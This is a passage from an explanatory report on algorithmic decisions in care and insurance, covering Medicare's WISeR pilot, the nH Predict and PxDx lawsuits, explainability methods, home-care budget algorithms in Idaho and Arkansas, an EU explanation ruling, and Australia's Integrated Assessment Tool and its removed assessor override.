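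CMS's actuary warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a newsletter article that opposes the pilot. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

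### What WISeR has done so far

The launch went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) discusses those records. One request had waited 83 days for an answer. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and said it would approve every request automatically until it was.

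Letters released in October show that CMS challenged four of the six contractors in the first three months, according to Hanson. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

EFF found that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected that many were unnecessary, so the numbers don't prove that requests were wrongly refused. But CMS also wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions".

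The evidence of delay is stronger. In a survey of Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be approved in about two weeks were taking four to eight, according to the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report*. Cantwell is a Democrat, and the hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome, but CMS's own records also suggest delays.

The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect comes from Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They compared how service use changed between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026 in the six states and in the rest of the country. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that monthly use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS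 prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in the use of services that didn't need authorization, so prior authorization probably caused the fall.

Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of AI, because requiring doctors to request permission on paper might have reduced treatment just as much.

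In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the WISeR pilot, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). The pilot was still running in November.

### The nH Predict and PxDx lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's algorithm concerns nH Predict, a tool developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

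Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that began in November 2023.

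The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care after promising in its insurance documents that people would make those decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that target applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day prediction. The prediction would then be very close to a decision, much like SCHUFA's credit score.

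UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions and calls that claim a "faulty premise".

No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims in February 2025 (the date given by Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*) because federal law overrode them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth documents that told members "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

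The case is therefore about whether UnitedHealth kept a promise, and the court may never decide whether the company followed Medicare's rule on individual circumstances. An insurer that had promised less might not have faced these claims.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers staff incentives and the work of the company's AI Review Board, but UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data and rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what staff did with the predictions without being able to check how the software calculated them.

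The same order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, but other changes at the company could also explain the rise. The judge cited the investigation to explain why older documents were relevant, and did not rule on what caused the refusals.

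The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask it to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The plaintiffs also want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, and in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to that claim (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana, which used the same tool, faces a similar class action.

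Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a much simpler system. It checks whether the billing code for a test or treatment matches a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that its doctors then refused the mismatched claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna says that PxDx is a sorting tool, not AI, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it runs after treatment. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

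Even if Cigna's answer is correct, the patient can still be left with the bill. The answer also doesn't explain what a doctor could learn about a claim in one second. If the allegation is true, the doctors had too little time to use their authority to change the result.

The US Department of Labor similarly alleged that a large claims administrator had refused claims automatically and in bulk. According to KFF, the company settled, and a fund will compensate people whose claims were improperly refused.

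### Do appeals repair wrong refusals?

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. The nH Predict complaint alleges that 0.2% of patients appealed and about 90% of the appeals succeeded.

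| Out of every 1,000 refusals | Medicare Advantage, 2023 | nH Predict, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 120 | 2 |
| Overturned on appeal | At least 96 | About 2 |
| Never appealed | 880 | 998 |

The widespread claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint's figure. That figure covers only about two in every thousand refusals and doesn't show how many of the rest were wrong.

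Even the Medicare Advantage figures barely narrow down the error rate. If every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the number of wrong refusals in every 1,000 could be anywhere from 96, if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 976, if they were all wrong.

Appealed refusals are unlikely to be typical. Doctors have more reason to appeal when the case is strong, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate across all refusals. On the other hand, some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. An overturned refusal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent a scan that was missing from the original request.

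People who quote the figures often lose the distinction between all refusals and those that patients appealed. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress cited the Inspector General of the federal health department and wrote that 95% of "denied prior authorization requests" for care after hospital were overturned on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, for skilled-nursing stays, 95% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and gives 97% for requests that naviHealth handled. These rates are alarming, but they don't cover patients who never appealed.

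A better way to measure errors is to have independent experts review a random sample of all refusals. The Inspector General did this for a 2022 report, using refusals from one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the overturn rate on appeal, but it still affects many patients. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the sample doesn't measure the accuracy of refusals since then.

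Appeals help the people who win them, but often too late. A patient whose nursing-home cover ends has to go home or start paying while the insurer reconsiders. Under WISeR, a formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. Someone who can't risk the bill can only ask their doctor to resubmit the request.

Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, needed a steroid injection for back pain so severe that he couldn't walk. The WISeR contractor took three weeks to refuse it, and approval took another four, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Under the payment rules, the contractor should earn nothing for a refusal reversed that quickly, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks.

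## Can staff explain an algorithm's decision to the person it affects?

People who want to contest a decision need to know the reasons for it. They usually ask whoever told them the decision, often a nurse or social worker who entered the answers but had no part in writing the algorithm. Whether staff can help depends on the kind of explanation the person wants.

### Four questions about one care score

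Suppose Joan Ellery, the invented patient with the mole, now needs help at home, and her council uses a scoring rule, also invented, to decide how much she gets. An assessor gives her 4 points for mobility, 3 for continence, 1 for cognition (memory and thinking) and 2 for living alone. Her total of 10 points gives her eight hours of help a week. With 11 points she would get twelve hours.

If Ellery asks why she got eight hours, she could mean any of four things.

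| What she may want to know | Answer | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system work? | An assessor scores four needs, software adds them up, and the total sets the hours | Any trained assessor |
| Why did I get this result? | 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10, and the next level starts at 11 | Anyone with her score sheet |
| What would have changed it? | One more point on any of the four needs | Anyone who also knows the scoring scale |
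| Why is the rule like this? | The arithmetic can't say | Whoever chose the points and the threshold |

A borrower who learns what would have changed a refusal can try to earn more or pay off a debt. Ellery can't sensibly try to increase her care needs, but she can use the answer to see where a mistake in her assessment would matter. For example, the assessor may have come on a good morning and given her 1 for cognition when her daughter would have described problems worth 2. Ellery would then get four fewer hours of care a week than she would with the higher score.

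An assessor can explain the sum perfectly without knowing why the rule takes this form. The council may have chosen 11 as the threshold because a study showed that people above it need more help, or because that was what it could afford.

### How software explains other software

A learned model has no score sheet to read out, so its developers often use a second program to explain it.

Feature attribution is one method, which divides a result among the inputs. Say the average applicant to Ellery's council scores 2 for mobility, 1 for continence, 2 for cognition and 1 for living alone, a total of 6. Ellery scores 4 points above average. Mobility and continence each add 2 to that difference, living alone adds 1, and cognition subtracts 1.

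Working out which answers affected a learned model's result requires running the model many times. A technique called SHAP feeds the model different mixtures of the person's real answers and stand-in values, and averages how much the result changes when each real answer replaces its stand-in. Another, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. With a photograph, LIME can hide patches of the picture to find which ones matter.

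A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. For Ellery, anyone can find that change by eye, but for a learned model a program has to search for it and will usually find several. Somebody must then decide which change counts as smallest and discard useless ones, such as being ten years younger.

These methods can mislead even when they work as designed. Suppose the council's software gave 3 points for living alone and having memory problems together, but none for either by itself. If the baseline is a person with neither, SHAP would assign 1.5 points to each factor. A nurse who read out "living alone, 1.5 points" would leave the patient thinking that moving in with her sister would lower her score by 1.5 points, when it would lower it by 3.

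LIME has a different weakness. Its simple formula describes the model only near the case being explained. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, add that SHAP can be slow and works poorly when inputs rise and fall together, as age and frailty do. Their paper is a review of other people's research, but these limits are well known.

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the result, but it is easy to read too much into them. A nurse can't tell from a bright patch at the edge of a mole whether the model responded to the shape of the edge, its colour, or a ruler in the picture.

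### Do explanations help people notice wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some advice from a sound model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

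| AI advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the bad advice, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The study used written cases. Heat maps are also only one kind of explanation, and a better one might do more.

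A newer study suggests that whether explanations help may depend on the clinician. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without, though a study of ten people is too small to show who benefits.

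*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do better with a simple model whose workings they can see. Its 3,800 participants used models that predicted the price of New York apartments. People who could see the workings of a short formula were better at guessing what it would predict. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. Ellery's assessor has an advantage over them because she has been in Ellery's kitchen and can compare the score with what she saw there.

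Research on the people affected by these decisions has more often measured whether a decision feels fair. Yurrita and colleagues' *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) studied 267 people in an imaginary loan application. Explanations improved their view of how well the lender had informed them. This is useful, but a person can feel well informed and still not notice that her cognition score is wrong.

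### Idaho's secret sum

Two American disputes over home care come closer to Ellery's problem than any of these experiments.

Idaho pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Around 2011 it introduced a new formula, and some people's funds dropped by as much as 42%, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. When they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012 (K.W. v. Armstrong) and forced the state to reveal the formula early in the case, according to its *ACLU seeks statewide due process protections*.

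The secret formula used only addition and subtraction. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows the calculation for a woman known as K.C. An assessor entered her needs, and the software supplied the dollar amounts. It started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her budget. Anyone with the list of amounts could have explained K.C.'s result to her.

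Justifying the amounts was much harder. The state began with 3,512 records of past care, but its software could use only 733 after the state discarded the faulty and incomplete ones. State staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of people, or roughly 360 to 540 of the 3,600 or so in the programme. The state knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. It had also abolished a step in which a person reconsidered the software's figure. Reviewers had judged 62% of the budgets that went through this step too low and raised them. As with successful insurance appeals, that figure may be well above the error rate for everyone.

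Much of the case was about the letters notifying people of budget cuts. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order against cutting budgets without proper notice, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports. The court wanted enough detail for people to prepare a response. The state's third version of the letter let the assessor tick a box to state that she had "observed or verified" a change. If she had relied on someone else's remark that a man could now dress himself, the letter might not mention it, and he would not know what to dispute. Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected the letter and suggested separate boxes for what the assessor saw herself and what she verified another way, with a compulsory line explaining how.

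Assessors also used a commercial scoring booklet, and a difference of a few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at specific questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would be coached on their answers. The judge held that these restrictions breached due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and said that a protective order covering only the necessary pages would address most of the publisher's concerns.

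Many people would have needed help to appeal even if the letter had been perfect. One service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice, and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. The judge ordered the state to plan how it would find every participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut.

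Idaho later wanted to adopt a different assessment, whose publisher does not let the people assessed read its manual. The state argued that releasing the manual early could invalidate the new tool and cause the state to lose the publisher's cooperation, according to a 2023 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. The judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic", according to ACLU of Idaho (2023). The state tried again and lost again in 2024, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*.

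By then it had missed a June 2022 deadline for a replacement, and it still had no new budget tool in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. A special master, an outsider the court appointed in 2024, was helping the two sides choose one.

### Arkansas could not explain its own algorithm

Idaho's officials had an explanation and refused to share it. In Arkansas, the officials in charge apparently had none.

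Until 2016, Arkansas nurses visited disabled and older people at home, asked about their needs and decided how many hours of care they should get. From January 2016 the nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but software then put each person into one of 23 groups with a fixed number of hours. A state review that May found that 47% of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. These details come from Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout by the lawyers who fought the cuts. According to the handout, the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The nurses did not know how it worked either.

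The rules covered 16 pages, and the state admitted that it had lost the data it used to set the hours for each group. So it couldn't have justified the hours even if somebody had understood the rules.

Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that hundreds of people had their hours cut because the vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this emerged only through a lawsuit. A nurse who knew that cerebral palsy was supposed to raise a person's hours might have noticed the error within weeks.

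The courts stopped the cuts on narrower grounds than a right to an explanation. In November 2016 a federal judge found that the state had given inadequate notice of the new way of setting hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Two months later seven people sued in state court, alleging that the algorithm had reduced their hours by an average of 43%. The court temporarily barred the state from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

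In May 2018 the trial court barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. The court did so because, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change when the rule was first adopted. With a notice that did, the state might have been able to keep using the algorithm even though nobody in the department understood how it worked.

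The state could not hand the decision back to nurses either. A federal official told Arkansas that the Medicaid agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. Arkansas had defended the switch to an algorithm by saying that the nurses' decisions were arbitrary and open to favouritism.

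Arkansas's nurses may have known unusually little, since lawsuits bring out the worst cases. But Upturn's *Calculated Need*, a report critical of American home-care algorithms, finds that states commonly defer to vendors' expertise and conceal the assessments and algorithms from the public, so staff in those states would have trouble explaining much.

### Simple rules or accurate models?

Richard Eppink, the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, concluded from his case that a formula too complex for the people it affects is not doing its job. He was speaking to the news site The Verge, in a 2018 article that University of Michigan IHPI reproduces. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who develops systems of the kind Arkansas used, called this argument "really strange". He accepts that most people can't easily understand the algorithm, but says the same is true of his washing machine.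 He thinks a more detailed system serves the public better, and that people will at some point have to trust the experts. Fries also recommends letting staff adjust the results and introducing changes gradually, and he says Arkansas ignored his advice.

The washing machine is a better comparison for diagnosis than for home care. Its owner can see whether the clothes are clean, and a laboratory can examine a mole and prove that the software was wrong, so a hospital can count and publish the software's errors. If a model finds more melanomas than a simple checklist, most patients would sensibly choose the model, even if nobody can explain why it labelled their own mole as it did.

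Whether Ellery needed twelve hours of help or eight depends partly on what the council thinks it owes people who can't manage alone, and on how much money it has, so no test can settle it. Upturn argues that talk of accuracy turns this political question into a technical one. That seems right for care hours. If so, a rule that people can read and argue about is worth having even if a more complex one would predict past spending better.

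In medicine, the choice is often about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. Li and colleagues suggest using the simpler model if its AUC is within 0.01 or 0.02 of the complex one's. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Even a drop from 0.95 to 0.94 could mean missed cancers in a national screening programme, so a hospital would also need to count those before choosing.

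Idaho's formula is an awkward example for Eppink, because it was simple. K.C. couldn't understand her budget because the state had hidden the sum.

A more radical objection is that the law shouldn't promise explanations at all. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Zawati, 2025) examines a Quebec law that gives patients a right to have automated decisions explained. Zawati points out that there is no agreed definition of an explanation, and that developers, doctors and patients need different ones. He concludes that there is "no middle ground" and that the right will be either an empty gesture or a burden on doctors that holds medicine back.

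### What the EU's highest court requires

European law has since come close to a middle ground. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then sent her a score that showed very good credit and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It claimed that anything more would reveal a trade secret.

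The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of her own result. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse. It also can't just send her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

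That answers Zawati's worry about neural networks fairly well, since a doctor doesn't have to understand every connection in a model to tell a patient what information it used. But the words "actually applied" could rule out some explanations made after the fact. If a second program generates an explanation that doesn't match what the model did, the deployer may not have met its duty, even if the patient found the explanation clear.

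The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also prevents Austria from applying a law that generally denied people access to information when disclosing it would compromise a business secret.

If Ellery's council were in the EU and its software alone set her hours, the council would have to explain how the score works and why she got 10. The "one more point" answer might be enough to explain why she got 10. The ruling does not clearly entitle her to know why the threshold is 11. It also covers only solely automated decisions, so it might not apply if an assessor had a real say over her hours. Article 86 of the AI Act will cover some decisions of that kind.

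In Idaho, a partial settlement instead gave people in the programme, and the public, a right to inspect and copy the budget formula. Most participants would get little from reading it, but their lawyers would find it useful. Somebody has to read the formula itself to find a mistake like Arkansas's treatment of diabetes. A council could provide both the plain account and the full formula, since they are useful to different people.

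### What a nurse or social worker could say

Li and colleagues propose an explanation of AI diagnosis that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that AI is assisting, spends about half a minute explaining its purpose and weaknesses, and offers more detail. The patient then repeats the main points in their own words and can ask for a purely human review. The design is sensible, but Li and colleagues report no new patient data.

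A care score allows a fuller answer. Ellery's assessor could tell her this, and leave it with her in writing:

> You will get eight hours of help a week. You scored 10 points, and you need 11 for twelve hours. I gave you 4 for mobility, 3 for continence, 1 for memory and thinking, and 2 for living alone. The memory score comes from our talk on Tuesday. I haven't spoken to your daughter or seen your GP's notes. One more point in any area would give you twelve hours, so please tell me if a score looks wrong. I can't change the hours myself, but you can ask for a review until 14 May, and the help you have now will carry on until the review is finished. This advocate can help you ask. The council's care policy team chose the points, and this sheet gives their reasons.

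The remark about the daughter may be the most useful part, because it shows Ellery what evidence is missing. If her hours had fallen since last year, she would also need to know which score had changed and what the assessor had relied on. The promise that her help will continue has to be true. Three people in Arkansas appealed promptly and asked to keep their care, but the state still cut it off for several months. The state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle their case (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

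A nurse explaining a benign result from DERM has no points to go through. She can give the label, the error rate and the advice about changes in the mole, and say whether a clinician also looked. If she shows a heat map, she should say that it marks where the software responded but doesn't explain why.

The assessor can explain the decision only if the council has given her the points, the threshold and the reasons for them. Australia's health department has not fully published this information for its own home-care tool.

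## What happened when Australian care assessors lost the power to override?

Australia sets home-care funding nationally with a scoring rule like the one at Ellery's invented council. About 1.1 million older Australians get care through the home support system, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. A new Aged Care Act and a new programme, Support at Home, took effect on 1 November 2025. Since then, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has set the funding level of people assessed for ongoing help at home, and the assessors who interview them can't change it.

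### From the interview to the money

The assessor asks about daily life and can add any of 11 clinically validated tests, such as a memory test or an incontinence scale, if the person's answers suggest it is needed.

The software then classifies the person. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described three layers of the calculation in papers it released under freedom of information law:

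1. what the person can do for themselves;
2. how well their needs are already met;
3. "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complex than that of other people with the same abilities and the same help.

Suppose Ellery lived in Australia and couldn't shower alone, which would belong in the first layer. If her daughter came every morning to help, the second layer would record that the need was met, at least for now. Failing memory might count in the third, because it would make her harder to help than someone else who can't shower alone.

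The Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers. The third is a set of regression equations, formulas that add or subtract an amount for each factor. These amounts are estimated from data on earlier cases. An official wrote in October 2025 that the equations are not in the Rules.

The software can find that someone doesn't qualify for ongoing home support, place them in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which provides basic help, or put them in one of the eight Support at Home levels. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Each step up adds A$9,625 a year on average, or about A$185 a week, though the steps are unequal. If an hour of help costs A$100, someone placed one average step too low loses nearly two hours a week, and has to pay for those hours, find a relative to help or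 go without.

A second algorithm puts people approved for Support at Home into priority categories, which affect how long they wait for funding. At 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for the level they had been approved for, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, that their mother faced a wait of 10 to 11 months although she had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. For someone whose illness is progressing quickly, the priority category may matter more than the approved level of funding.

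A person, the assessment delegate, still signs the decision. She has the legal power to approve services and set the level, but the Act requires her to set it by the criteria in the Rules, so she has no more freedom than the assessor.

### What assessors could still change

The government decided to remove the override about eighteen months before the change took effect, ahead of the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which covers a Senate hearing on the tool. Assessors seem to have learned of the decision much later. HelloCare (2026) reports that they had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who helped design the tool, regards the finished system as a betrayal of what her working group intended.

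The department's emails show officials still working on the guidance in the second half of October 2025. On 31 October, the day before the new Act began, the department planned to release a new assessment manual and phone the assessment organisations about it. The manual allowed an override in only a few situations.

| What the assessor wants to recommend | Can she override the tool? |
|---|---|
| Short-term restorative care, to regain lost abilities | Yes |
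| The end-of-life pathway | Yes |
| Transition care | Yes |
| Residential care, permanent or short-term | Yes, if she isn't also recommending ongoing home support |
| Level 4 home support instead of level 3 | No |
| A higher priority category | No |

Assessors can override only to send a person to a different kind of care. An assessor who agrees that someone needs ongoing help at home but thinks the level is wrong must still accept that level.

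The department said this followed from the law. Section 78 of the Act requires delegates to set levels according to the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules gives the criteria for each level. The department called these criteria "prescriptive". If a person's answers meet the criteria for level 3, level 3 is the only lawful decision, even if the delegate thinks it is unsuitable.

The argument is coherent, but it doesn't justify the policy, because the government itself wrote the Rules to leave no discretion. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the official's email about the third layer, because a delegate can hardly check a level against the Rules if part of the calculation isn't in them.

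The override function stayed in the software, and assessors could still use it if they entered a reason. The department planned to monitor its use regularly from 1 November and to raise improper overrides with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The organisations had good reason to comply, because those five-year contracts were worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

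In its talking points, the department said the manual "clarified" when an override was allowed. One question it expected from assessors was "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors use their judgement when they choose the tests and fill in the form.

An assessor who disagrees with a person's level therefore has two options. If the assessment contains an error, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days. If every answer is right but the level still looks too low, the assessor can only tell the person that they have 28 days to ask the department for a review.

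### What the trial data could support

The department told assessors that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments. These assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data was good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry's review, one of the released papers, covered the data but not the algorithm or the department's modelling. The consultants assumed that in 2024–25 the new classification would run alongside funding assessments without setting anyone's funding, and they thought it prudent to run any such system that way for a period first. They understood that the department would test the model substantially, and that the results would help determine how much final responsibility a human kept.

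The reviewers declined to say whether the system would perform well enough to take the human out of the funding decision, because the department had not asked them to examine that. Their review is therefore not evidence that removing the override was either safe or dangerous.

The consultants did notice that assessors rarely used the two cognitive tests, one of them designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the trial. The department had to remind assessors that the tests mattered. An equation based on few memory scores is less likely to estimate accurately how much extra help memory loss requires. The department has since revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which may have fixed the problem.

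The gap is more worrying for Indigenous Australians. When asked, the department said that assessors could not override the tool for them but should consider culturally appropriate tests. How much this helps depends on whether the equations treat the scores from those tests sensibly.

The department cites the 2023 trial as evidence of testing, while Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing heard evidence that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both can be true, because the trial tried out the questions and collected answers, which the department then used to build the classification. To test the algorithm, the trial would have had to compare the levels the algorithm produced with what clinicians thought the same people needed, or with how those people managed afterwards.

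### The argument for giving similar people the same level

The department's main argument is fairness. It says aged care funding is limited, and that a standard method gives the same support to people with similar abilities and needs. If assessors relied on their own judgement, a woman in Perth might get level 5 while a woman in Hobart with the same difficulties gets level 3, only because different people interviewed them. Arkansas made much the same argument when it stopped letting nurses set care hours.

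The queue strengthens this argument. When over 100,000 people are waiting for their full funding, an assessor who moves her client up a level is spending money that might have gone to someone she will never meet. It's hard for her to be strict with a client she has just visited at home. Discretion can also favour people whose relatives know how to argue.

But a consistent tool can still be inaccurate. It could, for example, give everyone with motor neurone disease a level that was too low. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names that disease as one where people have gone without even minimal support. This is a party's press release, but Sam Rae, the minister responsible for aged care, conceded on ABC radio that there were a "small number of people for whom the tool doesn't neatly capture their needs", as The Weekly Source (2026)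 reports.

The critics quoted by Open Forum are less sure that the number is small, because each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and they argue that the errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. The 57% figure overstates the problem, since assessors use only the tests they need, and for someone who takes three tests the figure is 86%. A wrong score on one test also may not change a person's level.

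Their other, stronger objection is that there are no studies of how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need or how they fare. Without such studies, nobody can say whether errors are rare, or whether they mostly leave people with too little support. The critics suspect that the algorithm may give people less than experts would, especially those with memory problems or complex needs. Clinicians could check this fairly simply by classifying a random sample of people without seeing the tool's answer.

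### Who complained, and what reviewers changed

In the five months after 1 November 2025, people made 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions (about 198 a month), compared with 170 (about 14 a month) in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. Department officials gave these totals at a Senate hearing, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, a Coalition politician who opposes the tool.

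The rise is too large to dismiss, though a new programme usually brings more disputes and the publicity probably prompted some of the requests. Requests were also few compared with assessments. If assessors worked at the 2024–25 rate of about 200,000 assessments a year, they completed around 83,000 in those five months, and roughly 1.2% led to a request. As with American insurance refusals, we can learn little from the number of requests about the people who never made one.

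Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 requests.

| Result of the request | Number | Share of all 541 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers affirmed the decision | 92 | 17% |
| Reviewers varied it or set it aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers decided only the first two groups on the merits. Of those 224 decisions they changed 132, or 59%.

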